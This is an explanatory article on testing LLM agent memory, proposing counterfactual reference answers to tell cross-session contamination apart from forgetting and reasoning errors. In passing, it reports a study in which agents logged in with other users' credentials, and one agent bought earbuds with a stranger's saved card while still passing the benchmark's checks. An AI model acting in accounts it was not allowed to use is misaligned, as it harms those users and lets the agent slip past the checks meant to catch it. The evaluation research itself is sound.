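# Separating memory errors from reasoning errors in LLM agents with counterfactual reference answers

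## Why one answer key cannot tell a memory error from a reasoning error

An LLM agent is a program that uses a large language model (LLM), which takes in text and produces text, to carry out a task. The model makes a plan, calls tools such as a database or a web browser, reads the results and chooses the next step. Many agents also keep a memory, so someone who explained the billing rules in March doesn't have to explain them again in April. But memory can also cause a new kind of error, in which the agent answers a question with a fact from another job or another person, even though that fact doesn't apply.

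An evaluator who sees only a wrong answer cannot tell whether the agent used facts from another job or reasoned badly from the right ones. One way to separate these errors is to compute a second reference answer, the one that would be correct if the other job's facts applied, and check whether the agent's wrong answer matches it. The technique has no settled name or single inventor. Its parts come from research on agent memory, question answering and the causes of agents' failures.

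### Sessions and memory

A session is one conversation or task run. Once it ends, only what was saved to memory carries over. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, each session starts with a fresh context window (the text available to the model at one time), according to Anthropic's documentation. To carry information between sessions, Claude Code loads two kinds of notes at the start of every conversation. Users write instruction files, and Claude writes its own notes based on their corrections and preferences.

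Other systems store too many notes to load each time, so they search them instead. Memory then works in three stages. In *writing*, the agent turns a session into stored records. It may keep the raw conversation, extract individual facts or write a summary, and it may overwrite older records that seem out of date. In *retrieving*, a search procedure picks the few records that look most relevant to a new request. In *using*, the model reads those records alongside the request and produces an answer.

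*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides agent memory into writing, managing and reading, where managing means deciding whether to add, change or delete a record. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) divides it into formation, evolution and retrieval. However memory is divided, a fault at any stage shows up in the same place, the final answer. Mao and colleagues show a small model replacing a stored fact about a user's car with an unrelated preference for hiking, and nothing indicated a fault because the command was well formed.

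### Three causes, one mark

Suppose a wholesaler's LLM agent drew up a contract on Monday giving a customer, Alder, a 10% discount, and another on Tuesday giving Birch a 20% discount. On Wednesday a clerk asks what Alder pays for goods listed at $500. Monday's session is the *target session*, which contains the facts the agent should use to answer. Tuesday's is a *neighbouring session*, which has similar content but different facts. The correct answer is $450, and the agent can get it wrong in several ways.

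- *Cross-session contamination* is the use of a fact or rule from another session where it does not apply. The agent takes Birch's 20% and answers $400.
- *Forgetting* is a wrong or missing answer because the agent did not store or did not retrieve the fact it needed. No record of a discount turns up, and the agent answers $500.
- A *reasoning failure* is a wrong answer that the agent reaches although it had and used the right facts. It finds Alder's 10%, slips a decimal place and answers $495.

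An answer key with the single entry $450 gives all of these a zero.

Real systems make all three errors. *MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of tests for memory systems and includes examples of some of the failures. In one, a man builds clockwork automatons only when his motivation is 8 out of 10 or higher. The memory system kept the hobby but lost the threshold, and the model then hedged when asked about a day when his motivation was 5 out of 10. In another case, the model had the correct record, which was that a dog does its barking routine from the upstairs balcony. The question placed the dog downstairs, but the model still predicted that it would probably bark. When asked about a person the memory did not cover, the model sometimes noted the gap and then answered from someone else's habits.

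Telling these errors apart matters because their fixes have little in common. For contamination between users, *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) lists three measures that each blocked the leak in experiments with synthetic users: partitioning the store, filtering records by owner, and checking who owns the records a search returns. None of these recovers a forgotten fact, which takes better writing to memory or better search, depending on the system. In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026), retrieval accounted for 81% of the lost accuracy when the agent searched stored chunks of text, and 6% when it kept notes. A reasoning error needs a better model or better instructions.

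A wrong guess about the cause can make things worse. The obvious fix for forgetting is to retrieve more records per question, but when Garg and colleagues did so, they also got more records about the wrong people, which contributed to answers based on someone else's information. The obvious fix for that contamination is to keep every user's records separate, but this also blocks useful sharing. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning from Others, Acting for You* that a colleague's procedure for a coding task may be worth reusing even where the colleague's naming convention is not. On a web navigation benchmark, the share of steps their agents completed correctly was 2 to 4 percentage points higher when they could draw on other users' procedures.

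An evaluator also has to diagnose the errors at hand rather than assume the most common cause, because published results disagree about which cause that is. Yuan, Su and Yao (2026), in *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, tested nine memory designs on LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long, multi-session conversations. In every design, retrieval failures outnumbered the cases where the model had relevant records and still answered wrongly. *Learning to Retrieve Missing Evidence for Long-Term Memory QA* (2026) reports the reverse for its own system. On LoCoMo, 63.5% of that system's failures came after it had found the evidence, and on another benchmark, LongMemEval-S, 87.1% did. The two papers sort failures by slightly different rules, but most of the gap plausibly comes from differences between the systems.

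### The "last year" case

*No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of contamination. Several people share one agent that answers questions about hospital records. User A asks it to count last year's patients. The agent takes "last year" to mean the previous calendar year and answers 0, which is right. User B asks the same question but adds that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent answers 2, which is right for B, and stores the exchange. User C then asks the question in A's words, without defining "last year". The agent applies B's definition without saying so and answers 2, but the right answer for C is 0.

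B's definition was sensible for B's purposes, but the agent kept it without the condition under which it held. This violates a principle from another survey, *Always-On Agents* (2026), that a write to shared memory may narrow or preserve the scope of a fact but must never silently widen it.

To find out how often this happens, Yang and colleagues wrote 34 such conventions by hand, each harmless in its original context. Some changed the meaning of a term (count microbiology cultures as lab tests), while others changed the form of the result (report only "zero" or "nonzero") or the procedure (count each patient once, however many times the event occurred). They planted the conventions in two systems with different kinds of shared memory. The first, EHRAgent, writes code to query hospital databases and keeps a bank of past questions and solutions. They ran it on two collections of patient records,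 MIMIC-III and eICU. The second was a simulated Slack workspace in which the agent sees every user's full conversation history. Both systems used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They tested each convention on up to three later tasks from other users, all of which the agent could solve without the convention in memory, and ran each pairing three times.

A run counted as contaminated if the planted interaction made the outcome worse. For EHRAgent, Yang and colleagues compared the output with the correct answer, allowing some differences in formatting. For Slack, they had GPT-4o, which also drove the agent, judge whether the agent's behaviour reflected the planted convention. Contamination rates were 60% on MIMIC-III, 71% on eICU and 57% on Slack.

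These rates are high for a test with no attacker, but the setup made the agent almost certain to see the convention. EHRAgent's memory held only five records, the search returned four of them, and the later questions were designed to resemble the planted one. The rates therefore describe what happens once a stray rule reaches the model, not how often one does in ordinary use.

Comparing an agent's answer only with the correct answer also cannot show whether the agent adopted the rule in the planted record. On MIMIC-III, the agent produced no answer in 41% of the failures, often because its code broke. These failures show that the record did damage, but not that the agent adopted its rule. On eICU, almost every failure was a confident wrong answer, which is worse for the user, who has no way to notice it.

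Yang and colleagues then tried cleaning each interaction before the system stored it. A model rewrote the interaction to remove anything specific to that user, or stored nothing if it could not do so safely. Contamination fell from 57% to 6% on Slack, from 71% to 33% on eICU, and only from 60% to 41% on MIMIC-III. Slack's memory holds only conversation, so deleting a sentence also removes the rule it contains. The cleaning worked less well on eICU and MIMIC-III because EHRAgent also stores the code that solved the earlier question, and the cleaning did not change that code. In one case, a user had asked for the size of a change in a patient's respiration, ignoring its sign. The model removed that request from the text, but the stored code still subtracted the lowest value from the highest, so a later user got 26 when the correct answer was −1.

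Newer models still have the problem, although its size depends heavily on how the memory is worded. *Whose Credential Is It?* (So, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents log in with other people's passwords in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps with 99 users. A shared memory showed the agent another user's login for 84.7% of the apps its tasks needed. When the notes kept their usual wording, the two models tested used such a login in at most 3 of 60 runs. The study then replaced the user's own login with someone else's and presented it as the user's record. All seven models tested this way, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Sol, used it in 28 to 33 of 35 runs, compared with none without memory. Naming the owner in each note cut misuse from 92 to 1 of 305 paired runs.

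An answer key misses one kind of failure in their results altogether. In 29 runs, the agent acted in another person's account and still passed the benchmark's official check. One agent bought the requested earbuds with a stranger's saved card and passed all nine tests.

### Counterfactual answers and counterfactual runs

A counterfactual question is about what would be true if something were different. Researchers in this field use the word "counterfactual" for two different things.

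A *counterfactual answer* is a reference answer that the evaluator computes from the neighbouring session's facts, for the same question and without running the agent. For the clerk's question about Alder, it is $400. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) uses similar references to test whether models read the data in front of them. It alters a database and scores answers about the original and altered versions by the same procedure. In that test the model should follow the altered table, so the counterfactual answer is correct, whereas in the memory setting the agent should not give it.

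A *counterfactual run* executes the same agent again under changed conditions. Yang and colleagues do this by giving the agent the same task with and without the planted interaction in memory. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) require a strict version for any claim that an agent failed because of its history. The experimenter freezes the agent partway through a task, changes only the history it sees, and lets it continue. They argue that reading a finished transcript can reveal what occurred alongside the failure but cannot establish what caused it.

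Running the agent again with its memory removed can show that the memory made a difference, but this often requires several runs because agents vary from run to run. A counterfactual answer requires a calculation instead of another run, and it shows which set of facts the agent's output fits.

### The second reference answer

The method gives every question two reference answers, the correct answer from the target session and the counterfactual answer from a neighbouring one, and uses sessions for which the two differ. A wrong answer that equals the counterfactual answer is a *neighbour match*, and contamination is its most likely cause. A wrong answer that equals no counterfactual answer is a *residual error*. In the wholesaler's case, $400 is a neighbour match, while $500 and $495 are both residual errors. The method therefore separates contamination from other errors, but other techniques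 are needed to distinguish forgetting from reasoning failure.

A match is evidence of contamination, but not proof. *COFFEQA* (2026), a paper on training models for question answering, similarly notes that a model given an altered text may produce the answer the alteration was meant to produce without relying on the text. A match is stronger evidence when the agent is less likely to have reached the same answer another way. User C's wrong answer, 2, is a small whole number that an agent might have reached by miscounting, even without any earlier interaction with user B. In another of Yang and colleagues' cases, the correct answer was 1 but the agent replied "nonzero", which is very hard to explain except by the earlier user's request for exactly that word.

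## How the second reference answer is built

An evaluator who designs the test can choose facts that make the agent unlikely to reach the counterfactual answer except through contamination. The procedure has six steps.

1. Write the task as a function that takes a question and a set of facts and returns an answer.
2. Generate every session's facts as structured data, before any text exists.
3. Pick a neighbouring session for the target session.
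4. Run the function twice on the same question, with the target session's facts to get the correct answer and with the neighbouring session's facts to get the counterfactual answer.
5. Reject the pair if the two answers coincide, or if an ordinary mistake also produces the counterfactual answer.
6. Turn the facts of both sessions into conversations or documents, and check that the text supports both answers.

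No published benchmark appears to follow all six. *StaleBench* (2026) comes close in the special case where the neighbouring session holds an older version of the same fact. It feeds dated facts into a memory store in order (a cyclist rides for one team, then for another) and asks for the current one. The source of the facts determines which version is current, so the benchmark can count stale answers separately from misses. The answer to each question is a stored value, so the older value is already the counterfactual answer and doesn't have to be computed. *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (Tran, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also uses counterfactuals to look for misapplied memories, but it keeps the memory fixed, changes the question and measures how the model's internal activations shift, which requires no reference answer.

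### The task as a function

The correct answer is *f*(*q*, *T*) and the counterfactual answer is *f*(*q*, *N*), where *q* is the question, *T* the target session's facts and *N* the neighbouring session's facts. The function *f* is ordinary code, so it always returns the same result for the same inputs. Both calls use the same question, so a question that names project Alder still names Alder when the function runs on project Birch's facts. The function then uses Birch's numbers in place of Alder's, which requires both sessions to have the same kinds of facts.

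The facts that *f* takes as inputs can include rules. In Yang and colleagues' hospital case, one input would be the user's definition of "last year".

Facts that properly apply to every session, such as a sales tax rate, go into both calls unchanged. An agent that learned the tax rate while working on Birch and applies it to Alder has done nothing wrong. The evaluator must decide which facts are shared before seeing any of the agent's answers. The method doesn't suit questions that no program can answer, such as whether a customer would like a new product.

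### Alder, Birch and Cedar

Suppose now that Alder and Birch are projects at a consultancy. Alder's clients pay $80 an hour with a 10% discount, and Birch's pay $95 an hour with a 20% discount. The agent learns each set of terms in a separate session. Later someone asks what 12 hours of work on Alder will cost. The function multiplies the hours by the rate and takes off the discount:

*f* = hours × rate × (1 − discount)

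Alder's facts give 12 × 80 × 0.9 = $864, the correct answer, and Birch's give 12 × 95 × 0.8 = $912, the counterfactual answer. But an agent can also take one fact from each session, or lose one.

| Rate used | Discount used | Answer | How the agent got there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder's $80 | Alder's 10% | $864 | Correct |
| Birch's $95 | Birch's 20% | $912 | Both facts from Birch |
| Alder's $80 | Birch's 20% | $768 | Discount from Birch |
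| Birch's $95 | Alder's 10% | $1,026 | Rate from Birch |
| Alder's $80 | None | $960 | Alder's discount forgotten |

If the evaluator computes only $912, it counts answers of $768 and $1,026 as residual errors, along with arithmetic mistakes, even though each uses one of Birch's facts. The evaluator therefore needs separate reference answers for partial mixing. *MemRiskBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents on long tasks, also counts blending two incompatible memories as a failure, in addition to choosing the wrong one. *SEABED* (2026), which tests reasoning about audio recordings, creates wrong options by combining correct facts incorrectly. When a question needs facts from several parts of a recording, some options use only some of them.

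Two sessions that differ in *k* facts can be mixed in 2^*k* − 2 ways, which is 2 for two facts, 6 for three and 30 for five. When there are many mixtures, some will give the same answer as each other or as a common mistake, so questions that depend on two or three differing facts are easier to interpret.

Cedar, a third project, bills $80 an hour with no discount. It is a bad neighbour for Alder because its counterfactual answer, $960, is also what the agent gives if it forgets Alder's discount, so a match couldn't separate contamination from forgetting. A project at $90 an hour with a 20% discount would be worse. Its answer is $864, the same as Alder's, so the agent could work out the whole bill from the wrong project and be marked correct. Changing the number of hours wouldn't help, because both projects come to $72 an hour after the discount. Even Birch fails if the question asks for the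 cost to the nearest hundred dollars, since $864 and $912 both round to $900.

The rejection step therefore has to compare the counterfactual answer with the correct answer and with the answers that likely mistakes would produce. For Alder, those mistakes would include leaving out the discount ($960) and adding it instead of subtracting it ($1,056). *Building Self-Evolving Agents via Experience-Driven Lifelong Learning* (2025) sets a similar rule for a language model that writes wrong options for test questions. No wrong option may equal the correct answer, and each must result from a different error. An evaluator who has the task as code can compute the answers and enforce the rule exactly.

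### Facts before text

Makers of memory benchmarks usually work in the opposite order. They generate conversations and then extract an answer key, which introduces errors. In *We audited LoCoMo*, penfieldlabs (2026) checked the answer key of LoCoMo, a widely used benchmark, and found 99 errors that would corrupt a score in 1,540 questions (6.4%). One answer names a Ferrari 488 GTB, though the conversation mentions only "this beauty" and the image caption describes a red sports car. The car's name came from a stock-photo search string that memory systems never receive.

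In 24 questions, the answer key has a statement attributed to the wrong speaker. These are the worst errors for a test of contamination, because an agent that correctly keeps two people's facts apart is marked wrong.

*Ground Truth First* (Spencer, 2026) cites this audit as a reason to start from the facts. A script with a fixed random seed generates a fictional user's life as a list of facts. Each fact has the dates between which it is true and the channel through which the assistant learns it (chat, sent email or received email). A language model then writes the chats and emails from a list of what each must contain. The questions and their answers come from the script rather than from the chats and emails.

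A verifier then confirms that every planted fact appears in the text, and the model rewrites any text that lacks one. The verifier doesn't check for invented facts. If the model gives Birch a loyalty rebate that isn't in the script, $912 will no longer be the answer that Birch's session supports. This problem is more likely in a test with two reference answers than in an ordinary one, because an invention in either session can spoil an item.

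Spencer's answerability audit gives some protection by showing a model the complete text and dropping any question it answers incorrectly. Of 220 questions, 215 passed. The other five all depended on an email from someone other than the user, such as a relative, and the model did not treat the email's contents as established fact. This caution was reasonable, but it left the questions without an answer that the text could support.

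An audit like this covers only the correct answer. To cover the counterfactual answer as well, the evaluator can ask what 12 hours on Birch would cost and expect $912. The evaluator can also show a model only Birch's session and ask about Alder. A careful model will respond that it lacks the information, while a careless one will answer $912. If the model answers $864, the correct answer has leaked or the model can guess it.

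*MEMGYM* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies a filter of this kind to questions about software bugs, removing any question that an agent can answer from a session about an unrelated code repository. Of 7,690 candidate questions, 21.4% failed only this test, and another 8.4% failed it and also had wording that revealed the answer. An unfiltered question set may therefore contain many questions that an agent can answer correctly from the wrong session.

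Knowledge from training causes a similar leak. In an early version of Xu and colleagues' deep-research questions, models scored between 0.70 and 0.85 out of 1 with no memory at all, because they had learned the answers in training. The researchers then replaced real names, numbers and dates with fictional ones. This change and some repairs to the pipeline cut the average score without memory to 0.11.

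The evaluator can also compare the scripted facts with what the memory system stored. Spencer did this for 1,092 combinations of question and memory. Answers failed 24.2% of the time when the system had distorted or lost the underlying fact, and 1.6% when it had stored the fact correctly. The same model judged both the stored records and the answers, which may have strengthened the link between storage errors and failed answers.

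Questions that ask for a number, date or name let the evaluator compare answers with code instead of a language model, which can accept wrong answers. LoCoMo uses GPT-4o mini to judge whether an answer agrees with the key. When penfieldlabs gave this judge a deliberately wrong but on-topic answer to every question, it accepted 62.81% of the answers. Most of these were vague answers that identified the topic but missed every detail. The judge rejected about 89% of specific errors, such as a wrong name or date. A counterfactual answer is a specific error, so if that rate carried over, the judge would still accept about one in nine counterfactual answers as correct.

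### Choosing the neighbouring session

A useful neighbour contains facts that the agent might use by mistake. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) suggests which facts those are. It gave 54 models sequences of values in several categories, and a program compared each wrong answer with every value the model had seen. In its two tests, 46% and 56% of the errors were other values from the right category, while under 1% came from a different category. An agent is much more likely to confuse two hourly rates than an hourly rate and an invoice number, so the neighbouring session should have its own value for each fact the question needs.

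Making the items more similar than that may add little difficulty. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) compared distracting material at three levels of similarity. Near-identical items and items that were only of the same type were about equally hard, with no statistically significant difference, while items of mixed types were 18 to 47 percentage points easier. So Birch doesn't have to be a near copy of Alder, as long as it has a rate and a discount.

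*UTILMEM* (2026) generates distracting conversations that reuse keywords from the relevant session and match its length, but are about an obviously different subject. They make the right session harder to find, but shared vocabulary isn't enough to produce a counterfactual answer. The function needs a rival hourly rate to compute one, and these conversations don't supply it.

Another option is to invent a plausible wrong value, but the choice is somewhat arbitrary. *MemToC* (2026), which tests how models handle conflicts between memory and tool output, requires a credible wrong value to fit the question's subject and period as well as the answer type. In one part of its construction, two proposals for such a value agreed on 46 questions and differed on 106. Taking the wrong value from a neighbouring session avoids this choice, because the session's facts determine the value.

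*MemConflict* (Tao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulates 12 users, each with about 52 sessions over four years, and plants conflicting statements about a user in different sessions. Between those sessions it inserts a distractor, which is a similar fact that is true of someone or something else in the user's life. For a question about the user's birthplace, the distractor could be a sister's birthplace. Human reviewers check that the dialogue attributes each fact to the right person, which is essential because a careless sentence could make the sister's birthplace a legitimate answer.

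When Tao and colleagues removed the distractors, all six memory systems they tested became more accurate. But they scored each answer only as right or wrong, so the improvement doesn't show how often a system had answered with the sister's birthplace and how often the distractors had hurt it in some other way. The process that builds the benchmark records the distractor's value, so comparing wrong answers with it should take little work.

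The order of the sessions can change the result. Spencer tested a memory that searches for similar records, and its accuracy on the oldest material fell from 88.9% after three weeks to 70.4% after nine, as newer, similar records crowded out the old ones. This suggests that a neighbour causes more errors when it comes after the target session. But *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* found intrusions in both directions, with early values displacing later ones and vice versa. Distance also matters. In MemConflict, all six systems did worse when 20 to 25 sessions separated the competing facts than when 5 to 10 did.

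Asking about each project in turn covers both orders. When the question is about 12 hours on Birch, $912 becomes the correct answer and $864 the counterfactual one. The same text then supplies two items, one in which the neighbour comes before the target session and one in which it comes after. Swapping the two answers also exposes an agent that tends to answer $912 whatever the question.

The number of neighbours is a compromise, because more of them give the agent more chances to go wrong but also increase the number of possible answers. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) added up to six memories from the same subject area to 60 test cases and found a small but steady decline in response quality, from 13.26 to 12.63 points with one model as judge and from 13.35 to 12.48 with another. If each of *k* facts can come from the target session or any of *m* neighbours, there are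 (*m* + 1)^*k* combinations. One neighbour and two facts give 4, while five neighbours and three facts give 216, enough that a random slip has a fair chance of matching one of them. An evaluator who wants a long and realistic history can use one or two true neighbours and fill the rest with sessions that contain no rates or discounts.

### Which session's facts apply

If someone asks the cost of 12 hours of work but doesn't name a project, $912 and $864 are equally defensible. Every item therefore needs a rule that determines which facts apply. MemRiskBench attaches one to each episode in which memories conflict. The rule may favour the latest record, a trusted source or an explicit correction, or it may depend on scope (the user or task a record belongs to). The agent must be able to learn the rule from the question or the sessions, or it will be penalised for failing to guess which rule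 the evaluator intended.

The function can also select facts by date. Spencer's script gives every fact a period of validity, so when a question asks about a given day, the function uses the facts that held then. If Alder's discount changes in June, the old discount is correct for a question about May but is a source of contamination for one about July.

*GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) also tests who was entitled to know a fact. In a typical item, the agent must decide whether Morgan could have known that a customer was likely to leave, given only what Morgan could access on March 5. The customer appears in a report dated March 12, so "yes" may look right but relies on later information. A configuration file specifies each role's access and each document's date, and a program checks the agent's answer and every document the agent opened against that file. In one case, an agent concluded that an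 HR employee could have known about a design discussion because she had attended a meeting with the people involved. Her role had no access to meeting transcripts, and the program recorded seven violations as the agent opened those transcripts.

This kind of scoring also catches an agent that gives the right answer on the strength of another user's memory, which a comparison of answers cannot do. (GroundEval has a set of questions called "Counterfactual", but these concern cause and effect, such as whether a report would have appeared sooner if someone had resolved a problem earlier. They involve no second reference answer.)

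Flynt also tries to keep answers out of the wording of its questions. It withholds the correct answer from the model that phrases them, and a program rejects any draft that contains it. Even so, on the 30 questions about what someone could have known, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.214 with access to the documents and 0.200 without. Flynt treats a small gap like this as a sign that the wording alone may give answers away. The same check would be useful for a test with two reference answers, where an agent given no sessions should produce neither $864 nor $912.

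### When the result is a changed database or file

Many agents finish a task by changing something, such as a booking, a customer record or a piece of code. For these tasks, the function *f* returns the state of the database after the task. The evaluator saves a copy of the starting state, carries out the task with the target session's facts and saves the result. The evaluator then restores the copy and repeats the task with the neighbouring session's facts. Suppose the agent has to enter an invoice for 12 hours on Alder. The two end states have the same project and hours, but the amount is $864 in one and $912 in the other. Only the fields that differ can show which session's facts the agent used. Record numbers and timestamps vary from run to run, so the comparison should ignore them.

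The starting data must allow the two sets of facts to produce different results. *COUNTERMEM* (2026), a system that stores tested corrections for an agent to reuse, gives an example. A request for people aged at least 18 calls for the condition "age ≥ 18", but an agent may write "age > 18". The system runs the corrected query on the same database state and compares the results. If nobody in the database is exactly 18, both queries return the same people. An evaluator therefore needs an 18-year-old in the table to tell which rule an agent followed.

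The neighbour's values must also be ones the database will accept. An invalid identifier would only trigger an error and leave the database unchanged, as happens when an agent gives up. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) intercepts an agent's first tool call and replaces one important value with a wrong but valid one, such as another patient's identifier. Applying the same substitution to a correct sequence of actions produces a counterfactual end state.

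The evaluator has to compare specific features of files rather than their full text, because two competent programmers rarely write identical code. If Alder's team and Birch's team name functions in different styles, the evaluator can extract the function names from the agent's file and check which team's style they follow.

The comparison should include records that the agent had no reason to change. An agent might calculate $864 correctly but post the invoice to Birch's account. For the earbuds purchase in So and colleagues' study, a second reference state with the charge on the stranger's card would have matched what the agent did.

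## How answers are scored against two references

A program can score the agent by comparing each of its answers with both reference answers. Each comparison has five possible outcomes, including a *mixed match* for partly mixed answers such as $768.

| Outcome | The agent's answer | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Equals the correct answer | The agent used the right facts and reasoned well | Whether it got there by luck, or through records it had no right to open |
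| Neighbour match | Equals the counterfactual answer | Contamination | Whether the match is a coincidence, and which stage of memory failed |
| Mixed match | Equals a reference that combines both sessions' facts | Contamination by some of the facts | The same, with more room for coincidence |
| Residual error | Is wrong and matches no reference | Forgetting or a reasoning failure | Which of the two, and whether the agent also used a neighbouring fact |
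| No answer | A refusal, a question back to the user or a crash | Something stopped the agent from finishing | Whether it lacked the fact, was cautious or tripped over a stray record |

Runs that end without an answer need their own category, because an agent that has lost the record of a discount and asks the user for it has done better than one that sends out a wrong bill. But leaving these runs out would hide real failures, since many of those Yang and colleagues recorded on MIMIC-III ended without an answer.

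Some replies contain two figures, one for each project. The simplest fix is to require one final figure in a fixed place and score only that figure.

### Matching wrong answers to arithmetic bugs

The idea of explaining a wrong answer by computing it comes from research on schoolchildren about fifty years ago. In *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling*, Brown, Burton and colleagues (1977) split arithmetic into small procedures, such as borrowing from the next column, and wrote faulty versions of each, which they called bugs. Their program worked through a pupil's problems with each bug in turn and recorded which bugs gave the pupil's answers. For example, a pupil who subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in every column gets 14,222 for 15,300 − 9,522, instead of 5,778.

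One of their cases shows why this is better than marking answers right or wrong. A boy had to add 1,828 miles to 2,975 miles in a word problem. He set up the sum correctly but answered 3,191 instead of 4,803. Whenever a column added up to more than nine, he wrote down the digit he should have carried and forgot the other one. His teacher saw only the final answer and concluded that he had trouble with word problems as well as arithmetic. The teacher had thought his errors were random for much of the school year.

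Different bugs can also produce the same answer. Brown and colleagues built a game called BUGGY, in which teachers try to work out a simulated pupil's bug. One team saw the pupil answer 13 to 17 + 5. After trying two more problems, they decided that the pupil was adding the carried digit to the units digit (7 + 5 = 12, and 1 + 2 = 3). This rule fitted everything they had seen. But the pupil's answer to 21 + 39 was 15, and their rule gives 51. Adding all the digits in the problem gives 15, and also gives the earlier answers.

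The team had tried only problems on which the two rules agree. An evaluator can avoid this mistake by asking several questions about the same pair of sessions, each with a different number of hours. An agent that uses the neighbouring session's facts should match the counterfactual answer every time, while a different explanation that fits one question will usually fail on another.

The program could also combine bugs, for example a fault in carrying with the belief that 8 + 7 is 17. An evaluator can combine errors in the same way by computing the answer that the neighbouring session's facts would give after a common slip, such as adding the discount instead of subtracting it. This would move some residual errors into a more informative category, but it would also produce more coincidental matches.

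By 1980, Brown and Van Lehn had reported that BUGGY and its successor had analysed thousands of pupils' work and catalogued many subtraction bugs. But according to Orey and Burton (1992), in *The Trouble With Error Patterns*, such programs could not diagnose about half of the children they analysed. Testing for contamination is easier in one respect, because the evaluator knows every fact in the neighbouring session and can list the answers those facts would produce. There is no such list of all the ways an agent can reason badly, so many residual errors will remain unexplained.

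### The memorization ratio

A later precedent from question answering, *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021), tested whether models answered from the passage they were given or from what they had learned in training. The researchers replaced the answer in a passage with a different one, so that, for example, the United States declared war on Taiwan instead of Germany in 1917. They then asked whom the US fought in the First World War and sorted the replies into the original answer (Germany), the substitute (Taiwan) and anything else.

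Their *memorization ratio* is

*M* = *p*ₒ / (*p*ₒ + *p*ₛ)

where *p*ₒ is the share of replies that give the original answer and *p*ₛ the share that give the substitute. The models they tested are long out of date, but the scoring carries over. In the memory setting, *p*ₒ becomes the share of neighbour matches and *p*ₛ the share of correct answers.

The ratio leaves out every answer that matches neither reference, so it can make an unreliable system look reliable. In the study by Longpre and colleagues, one type of model could answer only by copying words from the passage, and its memorization ratio was close to zero. Yet at least 15% of its answers matched neither reference, and on a set of news questions 27% did, even though the study kept only questions that the model had answered correctly before the passage was changed.

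The ratio can also rise when memory has not got worse. Suppose 1,000 runs of an agent produce 700 correct answers, 120 neighbour matches and 180 residual errors, so *M* is 120/820, or 0.15. If a weaker model makes arithmetic slips in 350 of the runs that were correct, *M* rises to 120/470, or 0.26, even though the number of neighbour matches is the same. An evaluator should therefore report the count for every outcome.

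Longpre and colleagues also read 40 of the copying model's "other" answers and found that 25% were really the substitute and 10% the original. The scoring program had rejected these because it required an exact match, so "Amsterdam" did not count as "New Amsterdam". The remaining 65% were unrelated words from the passage. For the main model, which wrote its own answers, nearly half of a similar sample appeared nowhere in the passage. Numbers cause fewer matching problems than names, but a program still has to treat "$912", "912.00" and "nine hundred and twelve dollars" as the same answer. Reading a sample of the answers it scores as "other" will show whether it does.

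The spread of the residual errors is also informative. Diener, Frick and Kriek (2026), in *Determining the degree of randomness in multiple-choice question distractors*, imagine 20 students, 16 of whom get a question wrong. If all 16 choose the same wrong option, they probably share a misconception. If they split evenly among the four wrong options, they are probably guessing. The paper measures the spread with Shannon entropy, which is lowest when the wrong answers agree and highest when they are evenly divided. On a standard mechanics test, the questions with the most concentrated errors were those where most wrong answers reflected a misconception documented in earlier interviews.

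A cluster of identical residual errors from an agent suggests that the evaluator has missed a reference answer, perhaps the bill without the discount or the bill under a third project's terms. An evaluator who adds a reference after seeing the answers should test it on new runs, because it was chosen to fit the old ones.

### Correcting for coincidence

To estimate how often a wrong answer equals the counterfactual answer by coincidence, the evaluator also compares the wrong answers with the answer implied by a *placebo session*, a session of the same kind that the agent never saw. For example, the script that generated Alder and Birch can generate another project and compute what 12 hours on it would cost. If a wrong answer equals this figure, the match must be a coincidence. This requires no further runs of the agent, so the evaluator can average over hundreds of placebo sessions.

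Psychologists use the same method to study how people confuse items in memory. In *Swap errors in visual working memory are fully explained by cue-feature variability* (McMaster, Tomić and colleagues, 2022), people saw six ellipses and then had to report the angle or position of one of them. To estimate how close the responses would fall to the other ellipses by chance, the researchers replaced one of the other ellipses' values with a random one, which could not have influenced the response, and measured the response's distance from it. They repeated this 1,000 times for each trial.

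The random values had to keep the same minimum spacing as the real ones. Without this rule, the comparison would have been unfair, because an accurate response is automatically some distance from every other ellipse. Likewise, if the evaluator has rejected neighbouring sessions whose answer an ordinary mistake could produce, placebo sessions must pass the same check. Otherwise their answers will match too many ordinary mistakes, and the correction will be too large.

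The correction itself takes one line of algebra. Let *m* be the share of errors that match the neighbouring session, *p*₀ the share that match a placebo session, and *c* the share that contamination caused. The matches consist of all the contaminated errors, plus a fraction *p*₀ of the rest:

*m* = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *p*₀

Solving for *c* gives

*c* = (*m* − *p*₀) / (1 − *p*₀)

Suppose 1,000 runs produce 300 errors, of which 120 are neighbour matches, so *m* is 0.40. If *p*₀ is 0.05, then *c* is 0.35/0.95, or about 0.37. Contamination therefore accounts for about 111 of the 300 errors, and about 9 of the 120 matches are coincidences.

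The formula depends on three assumptions.

- Every contaminated run produces exactly the counterfactual answer.
- Errors with other causes match the neighbouring session no more often than they match a placebo session. This fails if something other than contamination draws the agent towards the neighbouring session's answer.
- The value of *p*₀ describes errors that contamination did not cause.

The evaluator can easily break the last assumption by accident. If the placebo answer is always chosen to differ from the counterfactual answer, a contaminated error can never match the placebo. Then 15 placebo matches among the 300 errors suggest about 15 coincidental neighbour matches, and the estimate is 120 − 15, or 105 errors. To use the formula as written, the evaluator can measure *p*₀ on errors from *isolated runs*, in which the agent does the same task with no memory of other sessions.

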